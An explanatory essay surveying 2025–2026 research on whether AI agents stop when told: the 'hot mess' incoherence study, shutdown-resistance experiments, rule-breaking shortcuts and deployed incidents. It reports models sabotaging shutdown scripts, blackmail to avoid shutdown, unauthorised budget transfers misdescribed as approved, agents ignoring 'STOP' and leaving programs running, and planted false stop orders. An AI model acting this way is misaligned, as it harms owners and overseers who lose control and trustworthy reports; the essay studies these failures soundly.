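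Each broom misses by 3 litres twice and by 5 litres twice, so their errors are equal in size. But only Broom A resembles the machines in the stories, because it always pours too much, as if it were aiming at 14 litres. Broom B pours too little as often as too much.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each one. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the automatic tests the model's code passed on each attempt. (The multiple-choice results use a version of the formula suited to probabilities.)

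In every setting, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions could explain this by making models both think longer and guess more, so the team split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

That comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. A question might have one wrong answer with a quick, tempting argument behind it and several others that need elaborate arguments. Longer attempts at that question would then end in a wider variety of wrong answers, even if long reasoning didn't itself make models less consistent.

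When asked a two-option question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 changed its answer in almost every attempt. This example was chosen because it was among the most variable, so it is not typical, but it shows that a single answer about shutdown can be poor evidence of a settled preference.

### Larger models and a trained optimiser

Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest ones.

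Hägele and colleagues also built a small test of whether a model learns *what* to aim for before it learns to keep aiming. They wrote a program that walks downhill in short steps of equal length to the lowest point of a bowl, and trained language models to imitate it. The height of the bowl at a point x is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the sides curve in each direction. The bowl had four dimensions and curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the walk harder. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable values and learned from about 20,000 walks. Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points.

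Bias here is how far the average finishing point lies from the bottom, and variance is how widely the finishing points scatter. Both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps, and suggest that small errors accumulate over a long sequence unless something corrects them.

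Averaging several attempts is one such correction. It divides the variance by the number of attempts but does not change the bias, as the team confirmed by averaging up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. Averaging 16 of Broom B's attempts would cut its variance from 16 to 1 and its incoherence from 0.94 to 0.5. But this works only for answers, not for actions already taken, such as emptying a bucket onto the floor.

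The team took its results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. In the team's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay, argues that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is hardly ever wrong but has an incoherence of almost exactly 1. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an incoherence of 0.

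The formula for the software repairs has the same peculiarity. If a model's code passes a certain test in a fraction p of its attempts, then

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = 1 − p

and dividing variance by error leaves p. Its incoherence on that test is simply how often it passes. A model that improves from passing one time in ten to nine times in ten goes from 0.1 to 0.9, although most people would say it had become more dependable.

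The essay also argues that bias can come from inability as well as from a wrong aim. A small model that stops halfway down the bowl has a large bias, but the halfway point isn't its goal. Bias may therefore fall in larger models because they are more skilled, which would reveal little about their goals. This seems right, and it makes the bowl experiment weak evidence about skilled machines with a different goal.

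The essay's criticism of how the team summarised the effect of model size is also fair. In the abstract, the team emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions.

*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a model's answers stay consistent with each other but gradually become less accurate. Such a model can pass every check based on consistency. Jennifer Kinne, who works on research risk and compliance at Harvard, has founded a business that sells a way to detect this drift, but the gap she describes is real, because Hägele and colleagues can measure errors only on tasks with a known target.

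The researchers accepted much of the criticism. One of them agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The abstract on the ICLR conference page uses "incoherence", but a later version uses "error-incoherence". The team also revised its blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherent errors as inconsistent. *From drift to hot mess failures* attributes much of the disagreement to people using one word for several things.

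In the discussion that followed, the researchers held to their main point. One of them replied that nobody doubts models will make fewer errors as they improve. The study is about what the remaining errors will look like, and companies train models to make fewer errors of any kind, without trying to change the proportions of each kind. If the remaining errors are mostly variance, a model that goes wrong will not err in the same direction on every attempt. The same researcher expects measured trends like these to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

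That is a reasonable bet for mistakes that appear in the measurements. A machine that hid its goal during tests would answer correctly, so it would add neither bias nor variance. The researcher replied that such a machine counts as biased because it consistently produces an outcome people don't want. But that bias could be measured only once the machine stopped hiding its goal.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers wanted. They believe the second kind hardly affected their tasks, which had clear right answers, so the study leaves out one way to get a paperclip maximiser. Where developers choose a poor objective, the team worries that the second kind will come to dominate, because more capable models will follow the objective more faithfully. So even if the accident theory is correct, it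 counts mainly against Yudkowsky's version, where the machine acquires a goal that nobody trained for. Bostrom's version, where an AI managing a factory pursues the goal it was given, could still happen.

A powerful machine could still do harm if it were incoherent. The study grew out of a 2023 theory by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports his suggestion that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability doubles from 10 to 20 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.6, effective capability rises from 8 to 12. The notes add that a prompt can make a language model act as a more goal-directed character, so a measurement under one prompt may not hold under another.

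### Why long tasks might produce steady goals

Yudkowsky and Soares expect further training to make language models pursue goals steadily, which training on text prediction alone does not do. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of their book's online supplement, they say an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it feels anything.

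Soares set out the reasoning earlier, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks call for this sort of behaviour because they involve obstacles that nobody can list in advance.

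Suppose a task has 500 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake makes the whole task fail. The agent will finish about 0.7 per cent of its attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, each step is effectively 99.9 per cent reliable, and it will finish about 61 per cent. Training that rewards finished long tasks will therefore strongly favour agents that notice when they are off course and correct course.

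Yudkowsky and Soares think language models have already begun to pursue goals persistently. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they cite a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 had to obtain a secret file. The server holding the file had failed to start, so o1 launched a new copy of the server with a command that printed the file. OpenAI had not trained o1 to be a hacker, and they attribute its persistence to training on puzzles in general.

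Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to end up with a single goal. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they guess that today's AIs are acquiring many shallow drives, like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence would inherit a messy collection of goals from them. Soares also argues in his essay on long tasks that an AI can behave as if it wants things without wanting the particular thing its developers trained it to achieve. The lack of a single goal in language models is therefore a good objection to the literal paperclip maximiser, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires only some drives steady enough to support long plans.

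The argument does not show that a system that persists *within* a task has a goal that lasts beyond it. Suppose the blender fetches apples for a customer who orders apples and oranges for one who orders oranges. It overcomes obstacles in both cases, but the customer supplies the goal, and the blender might obey an order to stop as it would any other order. This would not hold if training had taught the blender to care more about finishing its current order than about obeying the customer. Skill at long tasks does not by itself show which of these priorities it has learned.

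The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks their worry has force but is less alarmed. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that developers don't need to find long-term goals that would remain safe however hard an AI pursued them, because they don't need to build AIs that pursue long-term goals in that way. *Foom & Doom 2* is less optimistic about where development is heading. It argues that learning from text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons to feel comfortable about current language models are starting to apply less.

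### Persistence from outside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of both views. It examined a language model finding its way across a grid. The researchers found that the model had a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. The model evidently kept track of a goal while working towards it. But the researchers had given it the goal, so the study doesn't show what it would pursue without instructions.

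Models often stray from their goals over longer periods. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that agents still have difficulty staying committed to a goal over the long term, because distractions and accumulated errors can divert them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines one of the problems the taxonomy lists, in which an agent takes on a drift that has already begun.

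In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct items from a store of software, or to complete a set number of tasks, while a separate program checked the results. The agents often submitted duplicates or declared that they had finished when they hadn't. This is close to the reverse of Bostrom's machine, which keeps counting its million paperclips after it has enough.

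The remedy was a controller, an ordinary program that runs the model and tracks its progress. When the controller recorded what the agent had already found, agents completed 69 to 78 per cent of the collecting tasks and submitted no duplicates. On the pieces of work, a controller that kept a list of what remained raised success from zero with standard controllers to between 25 and 50 per cent. Simply refusing to let the agent finish early did not help on these tasks.

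The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also depended on outside help, since Alpöge guided Claude and Lean checked the result. Checking can stop errors from accumulating, so the growing scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured should matter least for work that a program can check while it is being done.

A system can be persistent even if the model inside it isn't. A controller that sends a model back to work until a checker reports success has a fixed goal. If the checker is faulty and never reports success, the controller will keep sending the model back until someone stops it, much as the enchanted broom keeps fetching water.

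## Experiments on whether AI agents stop

A faulty controller can keep a model working even if the model itself would stop. Several teams have tested whether models stop, some by giving them a level at which to stop and others by telling them to stop.

The best-known early case is a boat-racing program from 2016. It earned points for hitting targets along the route rather than for finishing the race, so no test of whether it had finished affected what it did.

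### Holding a quantity at its target

Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine a language model neurotically recounting paperclips. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked for runaway behaviour of that kind in two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote four simulations in plain text and ran ten trials of 100 steps. The models had to

- keep one bodily quantity near a target by eating potatoes, while random changes pushed it up and down;
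- keep two such quantities near their targets at once;
- share ten units per step between two goods, each of which earned less the more of it the model already had;
- harvest potatoes from a field that regrew faster the more they left in it.

After every step, the model received the new levels and its rewards. In the tasks with a target, the reward fell if a level was too far above or below the target.

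Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two they tended to let one keep rising. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both within a few units of the target of 100 until step 8, then began to overshoot on the second. From step 31 it consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and by the end it was consuming more than 300 at a time. The second quantity finished 10,978 above its target. The model still controlled the first, which finished 3 units from its target. In another trial it controlled both for about 40 steps before the second began to climb, finishing 227 above its target.

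The models failed in a similar way when they had to share ten units between two goods at each step. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku began with sensible splits, such as 4–6 and 5–5, but gave the first good a little more each time. From step 11 until the end of the trial it gave that good all ten units, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If the reward for one more unit is inversely proportional to the amount already collected, a unit of the neglected good was by then worth seven times as much. Telling the models explicitly that balancing the two goods was beneficial helped, but some trials still failed. In one of these, GPT-4o mini went from 5–5 to 0–10 in five steps and stayed there.

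Neither model settled into a steady harvest on the potato field. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the field to regrow well, while GPT-4o mini sometimes kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 when the field was already full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published logs of individual trials and chose not to report failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different steps and a trial in which the model maximises one quantity cancels out a trial in which it maximises the other. (For the same reason, the measure in the "hot mess" study could count such failures as mostly variance, although the model looks single-minded in each trial.) That is a good reason not to average the levels, but the failed trials could still be counted. Pihlakas and colleagues do report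 that some trials went well to the end, and that models which went wrong usually did not recover. The logs establish that language models can run away like this, but not how often they do.

The comparison with a runaway optimiser is also only partly right. GPT-4o mini's reward fell as the second quantity rose, so an agent that maximised its reward would have stopped eating at once. The behaviour looks more like a failed completion test, because the model had access to both the level and the target but they no longer determined what it did.

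A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy for a text predictor to continue. But copying doesn't explain why the models coped with a single quantity, and the abstract leaves that question open. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Cai and colleagues found the opposite fault in more recent agents, which declared that they had finished when they hadn't, so not all language models tend to run past the target.

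### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the non-profit Palisade Research, ran the best-known experiment in which models, unlike those in *BioBlue*, are told to stop. In Thorstad's description, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and each had to run a small program to get the next one. Partway through, each model received a notice that running the program again would start a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, because it could only do so by interfering with the script in some way.

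Without an instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

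A smaller replication, on the blog of the AI safety education organisation BlueDot Impact, tested OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times with Palisade's code. The model resisted being shut down in about 15 per cent of runs, although it was told to allow this even if its task was incomplete.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

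| What Gemini 2.5 Pro had to go on | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice during the task, with no warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown instruction only after it had finished the task | 100% |

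In the 93 per cent of runs outside the first row's 7 per cent, Gemini didn't always sabotage the shutdown. It often tried to hand in its answers early, save its work or read the script. But in some runs of the version with a warning, it tried to rename the file or remove the computer's permission to run the script. It also sometimes did nothing, apparently because it took that to be the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to keep asking for problems.

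The model's written reasoning supports their explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real puzzle. Given the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the experiment is poor evidence of a drive to survive. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than theirs, even in their version of the test. Nor do 1,000 successes in a row rule out resistance, since a model that resisted once in 400 runs would have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting. The researchers think harm is more likely to happen by accident, when a user's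 unclear instructions lead to a result that neither the user nor the model intended.

A critic who replied to their post thought that this missed the point, because the argument from instrumental convergence requires only an agent that notices that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, not one with a drive to survive. In the critic's view, the models followed that reasoning, and the clearer wording worked because they gave even more weight to explicit instructions. The critic added that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in the instructions, and expected more training on long tasks to strengthen such reasoning. Someone replied that the experiment is evidence only that a model avoids shutdown to finish the job in front of it, not that it has learned to preserve itself in general. The critic answered that both involve the same reasoning, and that a model need only think harder to apply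 it more widely.

The bottom row of the table shows that none of the three models resisted after the task was done, though a model with a general wish to keep running would have had some reason to. They behaved like Russell's coffee robot once it has delivered the coffee. The critic is right that the models' resistance during the task was instrumental reasoning, but it ended with the task, as the researchers say. The experiment didn't test the prediction that harder thinking would make it last beyond the task.

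### Thorstad's reasons for not generalising

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He objects to a further step, from there to the claim that future systems will resist when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- Nothing in the maths test would have caused any significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
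- It was a single study of a single task.
- Once the researchers had asked for compliance, most of the trouble came from one model in thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky.
- Google DeepMind's clearer instructions made the resistance disappear.

The point about harm is the strongest. An unexplained interruption of a maths test is not the kind of emphatic warning that Thorstad expects an agent to heed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would respond to such a warning.

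The point about clarity is weaker outside the laboratory, where an owner in a hurry will just type "stop". Google DeepMind's researchers found the right wording after reading the model's reasoning and seeing how it had misunderstood them. The point about a single model is fair, but it applies only to the runs with an added instruction. Without that instruction, three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time. The complaint about relying on a single task was also reasonable, and a larger study has since partly addressed it.

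### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns almost any record of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the record off at a random point, insert a request to stop, and have a model continue from there. The model can agree to stop, ask to postpone, refuse, or simply carry on with the task. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems describe when agents resist shutdown, is one of the team.

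The model can also check who sent the request. Agents that read files and web pages encounter text from strangers, sometimes including instructions planted by attackers, so it may be sensible to ignore an unexpected message to stop. To rule out this reason for ignoring a request, Biyani and colleagues digitally signed each genuine request and told the model which operator to trust. If the model asks for a check, the test program reports whether the signature is valid.

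They tested seven models on 50 records from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains repairs to real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded conversations between software developers and AI agents. They tried each of six kinds of request at ten positions in every record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Most of the failures came from three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The other four failed in at most 1.1 per cent of tests in each setting. Qwen failed in 0.9 per cent of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, so a low failure rate in one setting did not guarantee a low rate in another.

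The wording of the request mattered too. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain requests that began "Stop now, please". In all three settings, the models complied most reliably when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. One would expect this of an agent that carries on in order to finish, because a cancelled task is no longer worth finishing.

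A separate language model sorted the failures by the reasons the agents gave. The percentages are shares of the failures, not of all the tests.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
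| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

(In the remaining failures, the agents gave other reasons.) Agents that put the task first account for about 0.1 per cent of all tests on SWE-bench, 0.4 per cent on SWE-chat and 0.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench. These are the clearest cases of resistance. An agent that agrees to stop but picks the wrong action has probably made a mistake, and many owners would be glad to hear that a repair needs only one more minute. Biyani and colleagues point out that the agents' stated reasons may not be the real ones.

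Some agents checked the signature, learned that it was valid, and still did not stop, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. This happened in 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Kimi, for example, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, Kimi received a budget warning with an order to stop immediately, but treated it as a reason to hurry and apply the repair.

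The failure rate also depended on when the request came. On SWE-bench it rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the record to 1.2 per cent near the end, and in more of the later failures the agent mentioned work that was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench the rate was highest around the middle. Qwen's failure rate there fell from 21.6 per cent near the start to 2.9 per cent near the end, largely because it stopped calling the requests suspicious.

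### Ignoring the owner or obeying a stranger

The results were much worse in a version with no trusted operator and no way to check the request. Biyani and colleagues ran 300 tests per model on each of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They also hid 32 false orders to stop, which each model should have ignored, in files and query results it would read while working on Terminal-Bench. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

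| Model | Did not stop (signature check available) | Did not stop (no check) | Obeyed a hidden false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

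Fable 5 looks like one of the worst models in the middle column and the best in the column before it. Its low score for obeying false orders suggests that it treats a sudden, unsigned order to stop as text that anyone could have written. Gemini 3.1 Pro stops for almost anybody. An owner who looked only at how readily an agent stops would prefer Gemini, even though a stranger can halt it with a line in a spreadsheet.

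Most of the extra failures were silent. In 385 of the 502 responses that did not comply, the agent continued its task without registering a refusal or a postponement. This is hard to distinguish from not noticing the request. It resembles the story of Eucrates, whose pestle ignored his shouts because it did not recognise "stop" as a command. A request that the agent has no reason to trust is not a working stop command either, and failing to obey it is only weak evidence of resistance.

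The signature system may not have caused all of the improvement. The version with signatures also gave the models instructions about shutdown, a list of possible responses and a reminder in every request. Any of these could have made stopping seem more important or made it more obvious that the researchers were testing for it.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each record was to come from a test. These judges gave the two benchmarks average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 with the shutdown request, and over 0.9 without it. SWE-chat scored 0.79 with the request and 0.43 without it. The judges gave a separate set of records from real use an average of 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests look no more artificial than ordinary work. SWE-chat's rate of 1.4 per cent is therefore the most informative of the three overall rates, although the judges' scores don't measure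 what the tested model itself suspected.

The study has a narrower scope than its size suggests. All the tasks involve software, and the test blocks any command that the model issues after the request to stop. A model could therefore ignore the request, but it had no opportunity to disable an off switch. The tests measure whether an agent cooperates with the request. An agent that doesn't cooperate may still be easy to stop, because in ordinary use its owner could close the program.

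### When the permitted way to finish is blocked

An agent sometimes has to give up without being told to, because it has run out of permitted ways to finish a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-like tasks in which an agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds, and it could move credits from another team's budget without the approval required by finance rules. In another, the agent had to finish some analyses before the company switched off its machine, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

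The researchers tested ten models three times on each of eight variants of seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 runs.

Each variant changes a single feature of the situation, so the variants are more informative than the total. In the basic version, the rules forbade the shortcut, the official route worked, and the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, the number rose to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Making the rules vague added 4.8 points, and permitting the shortcut added 6.2. When the shortcut was permitted but useless, the models hardly ever took it. Telling them that the task was critical made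 no difference, and adding that their own existence was at stake lowered the rate by only half a point.

The total of 86 slightly overstates the rule-breaking because it includes the variants that permitted the shortcut. The reported differences imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those variants and another 14 from the variant with vague rules. In the remaining 54, an agent did something the rules clearly forbade, and 37 of those happened when it had no other way to finish.

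The agents usually knew the rules. A closer review confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of them the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limit, before it acted. When the budget was 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and explained that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents also described their actions falsely. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", though this doesn't prove that it meant to deceive anyone.

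Only some of the tasks involve tampering with a shutdown, so most of the 86 cases are not strictly resistance to stopping. They resemble Minsky's machine, which takes what it needs because the problem is still unsolved. The agents' failure is closer to a missing completion test, since they did not count themselves as finished once they had done all they were allowed to do. A small follow-up with the Gemini models supports this. On the three worst tasks with the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

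Blocking the official route is fairly artificial, and its effect depends on how easy the shortcut is to take. The models finished only 12 per cent of the blocked tasks. In the rest, they either accepted failure or did not find a way around the block.

### Unfinished work and the gap in the evidence

Unfinished work mattered in both the shutdown experiments and *Instrumental Choices*. Resistance disappeared when the notice came after the maths test, it was lowest when the task had been called off, and rule-breaking rose most when obeying the rules meant failing. By contrast, the prospect of replacement by a newer model and talk of the agent's own existence had no visible effect. The coffee robot argument predicts this pattern, but the tendency is far weaker than the robot's. Even Qwen, the worst performer with a signature check, stopped in 88 per cent of its tests on Terminal-Bench. The trained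 models' behaviour evidently depends on other things besides the task, including what people tell them.

*BioBlue* doesn't fit this pattern, because its models had no job to finish and lost reward when they overate. A clearer stop command might have helped GPT-4o mini, but a better reason to obey would not have, since the lost reward was already a good reason.

None of these studies measured how often an agent would try to prevent people from asking it to stop. Biyani and colleagues admit that an agent which manipulated its operator into never sending a request would get a perfect score in their tests. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Thorstad also discusses, Claude 4 used blackmail to try to prevent a shutdown. It had read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled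 the shutdown. One contrived scenario can't establish how common such behaviour is, but testing agents with 63,000 well-signed requests to stop would not have detected it.

The tested models are also no longer the newest. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra tends to break security and safety rules less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The overview also warns that models of its class could hide their reasoning from monitoring systems, though the evidence comes mainly from tests that instructed them to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain.

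## Deployed agents that went on when they should have stopped

In the shutdown experiments, researchers chose when to send a request to stop and how to word it. People who use agents for real work improvise the request and often send it late, and the agent's actions have real effects. Four cases from 2026 are documented well enough to compare with the thought experiments.

### Background jobs and a nine-day conversation

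In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own computers, email accounts and places in a chat group. They invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents go wrong. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a person's messages, files and schedule.

The team became interested in endless loops because of a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

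Researchers first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. This gave Ash a condition for stopping, and it stopped after about three minutes, when it found the files stable. Next they asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date. Ash wrote two small programs to do this, neither of which had a condition for stopping, then announced that the setup was complete and moved on. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned about wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two programs running.

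The programs Ash had started kept running after Ash itself stopped. Ash is like the apprentice here, and the programs are its brooms. Telling Ash to stop would not have ended them unless Ash also shut them down. Soares worried about a broom that suspends itself while a helper it has built keeps filling the cauldron. Ash's programs are an ordinary version of that helper, although nothing suggests that Ash wrote them to get around a shutdown.

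In the longest loop, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did this for at least nine days, until their owner stepped in. They also designed a system for coordinating agents without being asked, and Flux set up a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The loop ran slowly, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 45,000 words, in that time.

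Like Lucian's pestle, Ash and Flux had a task with no completion test. The pestle kept fetching water after the jar was full, when Eucrates wanted it to stop. But Ash and Flux were doing what the researcher had asked, which was to hold a conversation that would not end, and no one had told them to stop.

After a researcher complained that Ash had published his name, the agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still replied whenever somebody new addressed it. Ash had no way to mute the chat, so, as Shapira and colleagues point out, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed in its place.

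These results may not be typical, because Shapira and colleagues did not use OpenClaw as intended. Its makers describe it as a personal assistant, but the researchers opened it to strangers, let it run any command and encouraged people to break it. A stranger, not the owner, started the nine-day conversation. The researchers say they were looking for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. The unusual setup is less of an excuse for the background programs, because Ash wrote those in response to a fairly ordinary request of the kind owners also make.

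The study also found that the agents usually did too little on their own. OpenClaw lets an agent schedule its own future work, but these agents rarely did so unprompted, and they readily asked for instructions even after being told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this. A page of suggested corrections to *Agents of Chaos* lists points that proofreaders have checked against the logs, so some details may change.

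### An inbox and a database

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, had a more alarming experience with OpenClaw in February, according to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces. She asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's text limit, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

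Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6.00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and wrote itself a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She could not stop it from her phone. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she ran to the computer hosting it and killed every process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails, but Yue told the agent afterwards that it had been deleting them.

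Of the four cases, this is the closest to Goethe's poem, except that here the agent did the forgetting, not the person in charge of it. It lost a clear condition it had been given and then treated an empty inbox as the goal. Like Goethe's apprentice, Yue may also have lacked the right word to stop it. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the plain message "stop". If they were right, the extra words in her messages may have prevented them from working. This would explain why an order that any person would understand had no effect, but it rests only on readers' comments, which are weak evidence.

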